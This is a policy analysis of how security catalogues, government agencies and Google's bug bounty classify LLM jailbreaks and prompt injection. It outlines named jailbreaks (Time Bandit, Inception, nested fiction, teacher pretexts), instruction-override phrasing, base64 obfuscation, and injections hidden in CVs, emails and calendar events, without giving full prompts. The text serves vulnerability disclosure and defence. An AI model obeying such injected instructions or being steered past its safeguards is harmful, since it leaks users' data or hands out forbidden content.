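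In one passage, NIST suggests that whoever deployed the model might fix "the prompt injection vulnerability" after a successful attack. This treats the weakness as something to repair, but NIST sets no deadline and doesn't say who should receive reports of it. A developer could therefore accept NIST's view that a jailbreak is an attack on its system and still exclude jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure policy.

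## Jailbreaks in the MITRE, CVE and CERT/CC catalogues

Security teams also record attacks and flaws in shared catalogues, four of which matter for jailbreaks. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes two of them. ATLAS describes techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes types of flaw in software and hardware. The CVE Program numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, publishes notes on flaws it has helped finders and vendors handle.

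A flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, shows how the catalogues relate to each other. An attacker could use prompt injection to copy a private issue, a discussion open only to certain users. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303 and assigns it to the weakness type CWE-1427. The attacker's method matches the ATLAS technique LLM Prompt Injection. GitLab's customers can use the CVE number to check whether their version has the flaw.

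A jailbreak that only gives a user forbidden text in their own session is harder to place in these catalogues. ATLAS has an entry for it, but CWE-1427 covers it only in part, and the CVE Program's rules probably exclude it. CERT/CC has still published two notes about jailbreaks.

### Separate techniques in ATLAS

Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has separate entries for LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). The *LLM Jailbreak* entry describes an attacker who gets a model to ignore or circumvent its safety behaviour "to elicit outputs the model is intended to withhold".

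ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage of an attack. MITRE places jailbreaks under two main tactics. In defence evasion, the attacker gets past the model's guardrails and then extracts information or harmful content, such as phishing messages. In privilege escalation, the attacker makes an agent use its tools for the attacker's purposes. MITRE also mentions command and control, in which the attacker directs an attack through a jailbroken agent.

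A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear fits only defence evasion, and not very well. MITRE defines that tactic as avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software, such as a malware detector. Disguising a request so that a classifier misses it is similar, but getting a model to comply despite its refusal training doesn't involve hiding from a detector. Privilege escalation suits jailbreaks of agents better, because a jailbreak may let the attacker use tools that the agent would otherwise refuse to use.

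ATLAS describes other uses of prompt injection. An attacker can plant an injection on a web page to gain access to an AI system when a user or agent visits the page. An injection can also make a model copy the attacker's prompt into its output, which spreads the prompt to other models. MITRE notes that attackers usually pair a self-copying prompt with further malicious instructions, such as a jailbreak. An injection can therefore carry a jailbreak, as in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, but neither is a subset of the other.

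The two entries still overlap. MITRE lists "instruction override" as a common jailbreak strategy, such as telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, which is also the classic wording of a prompt injection. An attack can match several other entries too. For example, a user who encodes a forbidden request in base64 is both attempting a jailbreak and using LLM Prompt Obfuscation, which has its own identifier.

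MITRE's definition of a jailbreak is broader than NIST's in one respect, because it includes retraining or editing a downloaded model to remove its refusals. NIST classifies both jailbreaks and this kind of attack as misuse, but gives them separate names.

An ATLAS entry describes only what attackers do, so a developer can accept the jailbreak entry without admitting that its product has a vulnerability. CWE and CVE entries describe flaws in products, which makes it harder to fit jailbreaks into them.

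### CWE-1427 and the cause of a jailbreak

MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a flaw in which an application adds outside text to a prompt in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. MITRE classes this as a form of command injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command.

MITRE illustrates the weakness with an application that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user is supposed to type two identifiers, but an attacker adds an instruction to write a poem in the style of a pirate, and the model writes one. The developer can fix this by rejecting any input other than "CWE-" followed by digits. This fix would not work for a general chatbot, because it must accept almost any text and a jailbreak can look like an ordinary question.

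The entry's text leaves it unclear whether jailbreaks are covered. MITRE lists among the possible consequences output that the model's designer would not have wanted, such as racial slurs, and some jailbreaks produce such output. It also says that training that ignores malicious input can introduce the weakness. But in its advice on when to use the identifier, MITRE warns that a jailbreak's root cause "might be a different weakness", which it doesn't name.

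The warning makes sense because CWE-1427 is a good description of jailbreaks that override a ban in an application's system prompt, but not of those that defeat a bare model's refusal training.

In early August 2026, GCVE listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. The newest was in a set of Amazon tools for building agents, where prompt injection could bypass the consent required before an agent runs commands on a computer. As in the GitLab case, the attacker gains more than text that the model was supposed to withhold.

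### Whether a jailbreak qualifies for a CVE number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026. CNAs are the organisations that may assign CVE numbers, and many are vendors that number flaws in their own products.

The first part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability is the traditional test of harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins them, so it is unclear whether a flaw must meet both. Elsewhere the program gives a violation of security policy as an example of a security impact, which suggests that the second part may be enough.

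Suppose a user persuades a hosted chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, without reaching anyone else's data. CNAs must not refuse a CVE number solely because a product uses AI, and the rules provide a tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services. But this jailbreak fits the traditional test badly, so whether it qualifies depends largely on whether a ban on weapons advice counts as a security policy. The developer could argue that the ban is a content rule, not a security policy. The CVE Program leaves such questions to the CNA's judgment.

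The rule on imperfect defences is a more serious obstacle. CNAs should not treat a way around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. Classifiers fit this description well, because every classifier misses some harmful requests. Refusal training fits less exactly, since it shapes the model's behaviour instead of detecting attacks, but it is also imperfect. The CVE Program makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in a technique's implementation. A programming error that switched off a classifier for long messages could therefore qualify, even if an ordinary jailbreak did not.

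A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a CVE number. This rule applies only when the CNA is in doubt, and some vendors have already decided whether jailbreaks qualify. OpenAI is the CNA for its own products, and its *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks, although it calls them a kind of "AI model safety vulnerabilities". OpenAI also generally won't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers, which would rule out most attacks on ChatGPT anyway.

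OpenAI's refusal would not necessarily be final. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a number or does not answer within 72 hours, a Root, the body that oversees a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must direct another CNA to number it. When a vendor says that its own product has a vulnerability, CNAs should normally agree.

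In October 2025, the CVE Program's AI working group also presented a draft playbook with more specific advice about AI to the CVE Board (CVE Board, 2025). The draft focused on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group thought that most problems arose in applications rather than in models. The meeting's minutes do not mention jailbreaks.

A pure jailbreak of a hosted model would therefore probably not get a CVE number at present, mainly because of the rule on imperfect defences. A jailbreak that made an agent reveal another customer's files would have a much better claim to one because it would meet the traditional test.

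### CERT/CC's two jailbreak notes

CERT/CC published its first jailbreak note, VU#733789, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, on 30 January 2025. The note describes a "jailbreak vulnerability" called Time Bandit, which exploited the model's confusion about the historical period under discussion. According to the trade publication EM360Tech, Dave Kuszmar, the researcher who found it, had tried to alert OpenAI and officials but received no adequate response.

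CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, 45 days before it published the note. It also reproduced the jailbreak several times. The attack worked through ordinary conversation, even for someone who had not logged in, and through ChatGPT's search feature. During the tests, ChatGPT removed the prompt and displayed a warning that the prompt broke the usage policies, but still went on to answer it.

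The safeguard detected the forbidden request but failed to stop the answer, which looks more like a specific implementation fault than a filter's unavoidable error rate. Under the current rules, someone could argue that this fault deserved a CVE number even if the jailbreak technique did not.

According to CERT/CC, OpenAI mitigated the flaw. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the finder and said the company was working to make its models more robust against jailbreaks. But in the note's vendor section, CERT/CC lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and says it has received no statement from the company. The flaw did not receive a CVE number, and when CERT/CC reissued the machine-readable record in July 2026, the record still contained only CERT/CC's own identifier.

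CERT/CC's second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 25 April 2025), covers two methods that worked on several companies' products with almost identical wording. Kuszmar reported one, called Inception, which uses nested fictional scenarios. CERT/CC listed eight services affected by Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Jacob Liddle reported the other method, which starts by asking the model how it should not reply. It affected all of them except Meta AI.

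CERT/CC rated both jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own", but thought the risk was greater because the same methods worked so widely, which it took as evidence of a systemic weakness. It gave the rating only in the text and left the note's CVSS fields empty. It also used terms loosely, describing the second method in another version of the record as jailbreaking "through prompt injection", although the user types the attack and the aim is to get forbidden content.

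DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the only vendor whose statement appears in the note. It concluded that the model had invented the internal parameters and system prompt in the report's example rather than leaked them, and therefore considered the case "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The vendor section marks DeepSeek as not affected by Inception, but the main text names it among the affected services. DeepSeek still promised to keep improving the model's protections, so it seems to have disputed the classification more than the behaviour.

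CERT/CC lists the status of the other six companies in the vendor section as unknown and prints no statements from them. Yet it says that "various affected vendors" have sent statements and changed their services. Readers can't tell which services were still vulnerable when the note appeared.

This note didn't lead to a CVE number either, and the CVE list in CERT/CC's record is empty. Numbering these jailbreaks would have been awkward, because the current rules call for separate numbers unless products share the vulnerable code. The eight services run different companies' models, so Inception alone could have needed several numbers, even though Kuszmar reported it as a single method.

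CERT/CC handled both cases much as it would an ordinary software flaw. It accepted a report, notified vendors privately, waited, and published a note crediting the finder. It didn't need a CVE number or the vendors' agreement that a jailbreak was a vulnerability. A finder can therefore take a jailbreak to a coordinator even if the vendor's bug bounty excludes it.

### Publishing a flaw that has no final fix

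The chipmaker NVIDIA has made the main objection to cataloguing jailbreaks as CVEs. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers exist for "discrete, fixable weaknesses" and should help users find and repair a problem in a particular product. In its view, a number that only restates that models are open to manipulation adds noise.

NVIDIA also compares a jailbroken model to a database that runs a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies in the application that passed the query along. Likewise, the model applies its training, and the application has failed to catch the hostile prompt. This division of responsibility is reasonable when one company supplies the model and another builds the application. It matters less for ChatGPT, because OpenAI supplies both and the flaw would be in its product either way.

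The point about fixes is stronger. A typical vulnerability note tells readers which version to install, but users of a hosted chatbot have nothing to install and must wait for the vendor to change the service. The underlying weakness will also remain. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as reported in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

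Vendors can still block a particular jailbreak. OpenAI mitigated Time Bandit, and after the Fable 5 dispute Anthropic trained a classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber. A public record can also be useful before a fix exists. The CVE Program tells CNAs to number vulnerabilities whether or not they have a fix, and says that numbering doubtful cases lets people identify and discuss them. At a forum described by the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security likewise argued that CVE exists to solve a naming problem. By that reasoning, a jailbreak could warrant an identifier even if users could do nothing about it.

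A coordinator is most useful when a jailbreak works on many companies' models. Without CERT/CC, Kuszmar would have had to report Inception separately to each vendor, through channels with different rules. If the first vendor to block it had published the details, users could have tried the same method on services that were still vulnerable. A coordinator can give all the vendors the same evidence and agree with them on one publication date.

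CERT/CC managed this only partly. It notified five of the vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April, 17 days before publication. Microsoft does not appear in the vendor section, although the note names Copilot as affected.

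## Government guidance in Britain, Germany and the European Union

Unlike CERT/CC, which deals with one flaw at a time, national authorities publish general advice, and their categories affect many organisations' thinking about jailbreaks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats prompt injection as a vulnerability in applications and has discussed jailbreaks separately, under the name "safeguard bypass". Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) classifies both as evasion attacks, a term from research on classifiers. In the European Union, a code of practice for developers treats resistance to jailbreaks as a safety measure, while the AI Act, the only one of these documents that is law, lists model evasion under cybersecurity.

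### Britain's narrower definition of prompt injection

In *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (August 2023), NCSC researcher Martin R defined prompt injection broadly enough to include jailbreaks, as any user input "designed to make the model behave in an unintended way". The model might then generate offensive content, reveal confidential information or cause trouble in a connected system. The definition covers both a prompt that makes a chatbot swear and an attack that Martin R gives as an example, in which a researcher found that a maths tool called MathGPT ran users' text as code and used this to extract a secret key from the system hosting it.

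In the NCSC's more recent article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C defines prompt injection more narrowly, as a "class of application vulnerability". It arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then trust the response as if the model kept the two apart. For example, a recruiter's software might ask a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it for interview.

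Under this definition the flaw lies in how someone built the application, so jailbreaking a bare model doesn't count as prompt injection. David C never mentions jailbreaks and doesn't say the definition revises the earlier one. Two blog posts by different staff members are weak evidence that the NCSC changed its policy, but someone relying on the newer article would have no reason to report a jailbreak as prompt injection.

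David C mainly wants to correct a misunderstanding among the many security professionals who know SQL injection well and expect prompt injection to have a similarly complete fix. A language model has no equivalent of parameterized queries, because it only predicts the next piece of text. David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, its builders may need to do without a language model.

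The comparison fits the email assistant from the first section, because the assistant has access to the mailbox and the stranger doesn't, but it doesn't fit the swearing chatbot, because the user there isn't using anyone else's authority.

The main design advice, recommended by David C, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The rule came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to forward the owner's messages. This rule also wouldn't stop a jailbreak in the user's own session.

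Some of the other advice applies to both attacks. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword a prompt in endless ways. He also advises builders to keep detailed logs, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give early warning.

### A disclosure programme for safeguard bypasses

The NCSC had already addressed jailbreaks in September 2025 in *From bugs to bypasses*, a post written with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The post, by Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI, explores how far approaches from cyber security can reduce the risks of generative AI. It discusses "safeguard bypass" threats, a term that describes what an attacker achieves but leaves open whether the weakness is a vulnerability.

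AISI's own testing helps explain its interest. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes AISI's work on universal jailbreaks, which let users carry out harmful processes that take many exchanges with a model. Davies distinguishes these from a single toxic reply and compares them to a recipe that consistently produces harmful, accurate information. AISI's testers had jailbroken every frontier model covered in the talk, although developers' safeguards had made the attacks much harder.

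Kate S and Kirk start from the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which advises organisations on receiving reports of ordinary software flaws. Its basic recommendations include a dedicated email address or web form, so that reports reach someone who can help fix the problem. The finder of the weapons jailbreak in SpaceXAI's model had an address to write to but got only an automatic reply, so organisations also need people to assess the reports they receive.

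Kate S and Kirk think developers need mature security management and an established process for responsible disclosure before they invite reports of bypasses. Otherwise, Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, they might not handle the reports properly. Developers should also review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find before launching a programme, so that outsiders spend less time rediscovering known problems.

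Rowe names two kinds of programme, Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. Only the first kind must pay finders. The suggestions draw partly on AISI's experience helping to run and judge the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a competition to attack AI agents.

Several software security practices transfer fairly directly to jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies recommend a clear scope that defines what counts as success for participants. This matters more for jailbreaks than for most software bugs. A finder can usually demonstrate a software flaw by reaching private data, but people can disagree about whether a vague answer about explosives defeats a safeguard. The agencies also want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique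 identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them. An exact copy of the conversation is especially useful when the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

The agencies leave several questions for further research rather than listing software practices to drop. These questions show where the comparison with software is weakest. One is how to judge severity when nobody knows where the model will be deployed. A bypass that produces a rude joke in a chatbot might also make an agent misuse its tools. Another is how developers should mitigate the weaknesses they learn about. Blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working, whereas a patch often resolves a software report. The agencies also ask whether different organisations could cooperate on attacks that work across several models.

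Payment is also an open question. The agencies ask how public such programmes should be, because publishing a jailbreak can give other people a usable method while the weakness remains.

They expect these programmes to keep safeguards effective after a model's release and to encourage cooperation between developers and researchers, but they also warn of the burden of sorting and managing reports. Running a programme does not automatically make a model safer, since a developer could collect excellent reports and fix very little. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University whom Rowe quotes, agrees that bypasses deserve attention but thinks "disclosure on its own is not enough", because defences have to keep pace with attackers.

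### How evasion came to include jailbreaks

The German approach starts from evasion attacks, an older class of attack. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a study of neural networks, defined them as "specifically crafted inputs that shift the model's output". The usual target was a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a spammer might misspell a few words so that a filter labels the message as ordinary mail. Evasion attacks take place while the model is in use, unlike the poisoning of training data.

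Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Models*, applied the term to language models in guidance that the BSI wrote for companies and public authorities. The first version, in May 2023, had used "adversarial attacks". The April 2024 version changed this to "evasion attacks" to match NIST's vocabulary, although NIST's taxonomy files jailbreaks elsewhere, under misuse. Alt and colleagues define evasion as altering a model's input to manipulate its response deliberately or get around its protections. They divide it into three risks:

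- **Perturbation:** small changes that confuse the model, such as writing "$" for "S" to get hate speech past a classifier.
- **Prompt injection:** clever input that makes the model depart from its set role.
- **Indirect prompt injection:** the same kind of manipulation through a website, email or document that the model reads.

Jailbreaks fall under prompt injection in this scheme. Alt and colleagues say that a prompt injection can circumvent instructions placed before the user's text or rules the model learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings shape the model's behaviour. The category therefore covers jailbreaks of a model with no system prompt as well as those that override one.

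They illustrate prompt injection with a request for a newspaper article reporting a scientific finding that domestic cats are dogs. The model refuses because its developer has told it to produce only harmless, truthful output. It writes the article after the attacker claims to be an English teacher who needs a fictional article for a translation exercise and says that this makes the request permissible.

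The term "evasion" describes this attack quite well. A model trained to refuse must in effect sort requests into those it will answer and those it won't, and the teacher's story makes a forbidden request look like a permitted one. The term fits even better when a jailbreak has to get past a separate filter, since that filter is usually a classifier.

The email assistant is a less natural example. The stranger's message gives the assistant a new task, and the request to forward mail doesn't need to look harmless. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide called the AI Exchange, distinguishes evasion, which it describes as "Bypassing decisions", from prompt injection, which it describes as "Manipulating behaviour of GenAI systems". A jailbreak could fit either description, since it manipulates a generative model to bypass its decision to refuse.

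### The BSI's line between misuse and attack

The BSI also has a category called misuse, which Alt and colleagues use for cases where people use a model's ordinary abilities for harm, such as writing propaganda, phishing emails or malware. They say these cases are "not attacks on AI in the sense of IT security" because the model still generates text as designed. NIST, by contrast, counts a case as misuse enablement only if someone circumvents a restriction.

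Suppose a propagandist asks two models for the article about cats. One writes it immediately. The other refuses until the propagandist tells the story about the English class. By the BSI's definitions, the first case is only misuse, while the second also involves an evasion attack. The articles could be identical and do the same harm. The BSI's distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect the model's safeguards, but it is little help in judging how dangerous the output is.

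Remote code execution is one case where the categories are hard to keep apart. Alt and colleagues place it under misuse, a heading for things that are not attacks in the sense of IT security. In their example, a web application prompts a model to write code for a maths problem and then runs that code. An attacker words the problem so that the model writes code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents, which clearly harms integrity or confidentiality. Alt and colleagues note that this kind of misuse often involves prompt injection. A security team therefore couldn't use the BSI's misuse category as a list of reports to reject.

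### One set of defences for evasion

The BSI kept the broad grouping in *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*, a guide it released in November 2025. Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, describes prompt injections, jailbreaks and adversarial inputs as ways of carrying out evasion attacks while a model is running. Hussain, summarizing the guide in *BSI*, similarly treats them as names researchers often give to evasion attacks.

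The guide divides attacks by the kind of text they use. Some use coherent language, such as role play or gradual persuasion over several messages. Others use text that people can't readily understand, such as a request encoded in base64 or a string of seemingly random characters chosen to change the model's response. Both kinds can produce harmful content, leak data or disrupt a system. An attacker can type the text or place it in a database or log that the model reads.

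The term "evasion attack" therefore covers attacks by different kinds of attackers with different aims. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a notice from a German crime-prevention organisation, lists features that vary between these attacks, including the attacker's position and objective, the entry point and the component under attack. Someone recording incidents could use these features to distinguish the swearing chatbot from the hijacked email assistant, but could not do so with the word "evasion" alone.

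The BSI wrote the guide for developers and IT managers who run a model that another company trained. As with OWASP's list, a single heading suits readers who have to defend a whole application. Hussain describes recommendations at several levels, including input and output filters, process isolation, limited permissions and incident response plans.

However, the suggested starting measures are better suited to injections. They limit the actions a model can trigger, label data, make the basis for decisions traceable, and separate system instructions from user data. Like much of OWASP's advice, these measures would help the owner of the email assistant but do little to stop a user who only wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot.

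The BSI doesn't promise complete protection from either kind of attack, warning that "there is no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The article describes evasion attacks as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files. Its examples include a calendar entry that made Google's Gemini leak data and hidden text in an email that compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Readers could easily miss that the BSI uses the term more broadly, to include jailbreaks as well as indirect injection.

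The BSI has paid particular attention to indirect injection. Its *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) warned of an "intrinsic vulnerability" in applications that contain language models. The BSI returned to the subject in a paper with ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports that the agencies treat indirect prompt injection as an evasion attack that threatens availability, confidentiality and integrity, the three properties in the traditional test of a vulnerability. The recommendations on ANSSI's page for *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) include limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions. These mainly protect systems that can act or reach private data.

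### Safety and cybersecurity in EU rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, treats jailbreaks as a safety issue. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

The chapter has separate commitments on safety mitigations and security mitigations. Safety mitigations include training a model to refuse requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. The code requires developers to make these measures robust to adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The security commitment covers unauthorised access to a model, unauthorised release and theft. A developer following the code would therefore treat a successful jailbreak as a possible failure of its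 safety mitigations, and the theft of model parameters as a security failure.

The two are closely connected, since someone who steals a model can retrain it to remove its refusals. The Act also separates them less sharply than the code does. Recital 115, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, lists the circumvention of safety measures among the matters that cybersecurity protection for these models should take into account. Recitals help people interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves.

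Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity measures must, where appropriate, address attacks including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, which the article also calls adversarial examples or model evasion. If courts or regulators read "evasion" as broadly as the BSI does, resistance to jailbreaks could become a cybersecurity requirement for these systems.

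The wording makes that reading uncertain. Article 15 addresses unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a jailbreaker is often an authorised user. It is also debatable whether a model that gives a correct but forbidden answer has made a mistake. The job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is a much clearer case, because the applicant is an outsider who makes a hiring system give the wrong result.

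These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Why the authorities classify the same attack differently

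The authorities advise people who control different parts of a system. David C writes for security professionals, who can restrict what an application does with a model's output. The BSI advises organisations that must protect a whole system around a model they may not have trained. The EU code is for the companies that train the most powerful models and can change how those models respond to dangerous requests. AISI tests those companies' safeguards, so it has reason to care about a jailbreak even when it exposes nobody's data.

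Their terms also have different origins. The NCSC's recent article compares prompt injection with flaws in web applications, where the mixing of data and instructions is a familiar problem. The BSI already had a category for inputs that mislead a trained model, and extended it from classifiers to chatbots. The EU code separates safety mitigations, which protect people from what a model can do, from security mitigations, which protect the model from theft.

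These classifications can apply to the same incident. If a customer jailbreaks a German company's chatbot, the company could follow the BSI and investigate the jailbreak as an evasion attack on its system. The developer that supplied the model could follow the EU code and examine the same conversation as a failure of its safety mitigations. The company might be able to add a filter, but only the developer could retrain the model, so both would need to receive a report of the incident.

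## Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty

Official guidance mostly leaves developers to decide which reports they will pay for. Google has run a bug bounty, the Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), since 2010. It has excluded jailbreaks since October 2023, when it first published detailed criteria for generative AI, but it pays for many prompt injections. A simple test, whether an attack harms another user or Google itself, explains these rules better than any of the reasons Google has given for excluding jailbreaks.

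### The 2023 criteria

Google (2023) used the heading "prompt attacks" for prompts that influence a model's behaviour in ways the application was not designed for. The heading covers both injections and jailbreaks, which Google separated by their effects. It accepted reports of injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts or assets, and of injections into tools whose responses inform decisions that directly affect victims. It excluded reports of people producing "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content" in their own sessions, for example through jailbreaks.

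Under these criteria, the attack on the email assistant would qualify, but the swearing chatbot would not. The exclusion also covers hallucinations, which are false statements that models make without anyone attacking them. However much work a jailbreak took, Google sent reports of it to the same separate channel for content issues as reports of hallucinations.

Other parts of Google's criteria also required a victim. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, counted only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information.

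Another rule excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer is online. This rule alone would have excluded many trivial jailbreaks. The ban on reports about a user's own session goes further, because it also excludes jailbreaks that produce dangerous instructions unavailable elsewhere.

*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) states that Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year and paid out over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make changes, about the same rate as in Google's other bounties. Researchers kept asking Google to accept jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox did not commit to doing so, but said Google would offer selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their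 impact and recognise duplicates.

### What the 2025 programme pays for

In October 2025, Google moved AI reports from its bounty for abuse of its products to a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google counts a flaw as AI-related if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Jailbreaks meet that definition, but a report earns a reward only if it also shows a threat that the programme covers.

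The bounty has eight categories. The most serious is "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. The second is leaking sensitive information without the user's approval. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the others, which include theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, unauthorised use of server-side features, persistent denial of service, and phishing through web code that an attacker plants on a Google site for other users to see.

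The reward depends on the category and the product. Google pays most for flaws in its flagship products, such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini apps:

| What the attacker does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|
| Changes a victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Leaks sensitive data | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Enables phishing, steals a model or manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |

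Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single payment to $30,000. The caps in the last row come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Google seems to care most about direct harm to users, since its cap for a hijacked account is four times its cap for a stolen model.

A jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear or explain how to make a nerve agent fits none of the eight categories if it only produces text in the user's own session.

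### Which prompt injections qualify

Several news reports said that Google had excluded all prompt injection, but TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* named prompt injections among the flaws the programme covers. SecurityWeek listed "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues" as out of scope, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote much the same. Alignment issues are cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended.

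Both descriptions are partly right, because Google excludes prompt injections that only affect content, while others qualify if they have one of the listed effects. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* gives the example of an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to 30k* describes an earlier attack of this kind, which used a poisoned Google Calendar event to open smart shutters and turn off the lights. An injection that sent a summary of someone's email to a stranger would qualify as a leak of sensitive data.

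Google can therefore treat the same instruction differently depending on who supplied it. If a user types an instruction that makes Gemini open the user's own shutters, no one else is harmed, so Google pays no reward. If a stranger hides that instruction in a calendar invitation, a report of the attack could earn thousands of dollars, even though the model's error is the same.

Google's announcements in 2026 have mostly been about its other bounties. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, published in March, mentions new reward categories for AI features in Chrome but no change for jailbreaks. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Google overhauled its rewards for Android and Chrome in the spring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) still counted Google DeepMind among the developers that exclude jailbreaks.

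### Whether a bounty is the wrong format

When Google launched the AI VRP, it said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that a bounty was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Its bounties exist to encourage reports of security flaws and abuse, and to reward them promptly. Taken alone, this reason for excluding jailbreaks is nearly circular, because whether they are content issues rather than security issues is the point in dispute.

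Brown and Jaycox had already given more practical reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Duplicates are also hard to identify. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but if two people get the same forbidden answer by asking the model to play different characters, it's unclear whether they have found one flaw or two.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in early 2025, accepted a technique for shifting a business's rating on Google Maps with a flood of fake reviews, but not a report that a particular business seemed to have fake ratings. Google could divide jailbreaks the same way, by rewarding a reusable method that works on many forbidden questions and sending single bad answers to the content channel. The rules also allowed the reward panel to treat closely related reports as one.

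Fake reviews are also content, so Google can't be excluding jailbreaks just because they produce content. Unlike jailbreaks, fake reviews mislead other Google Maps users.

Jailbreaks can also be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox explain that even a clear video may not be enough, because closely related models can respond differently and a prompt might work only once in a hundred attempts. Reproducing injections burdens staff too, yet Google pays for those. Staff can at least check an injection's effect, such as an unlocked door or a forwarded email. With a jailbreak, they may also have to decide whether the answer was dangerous.

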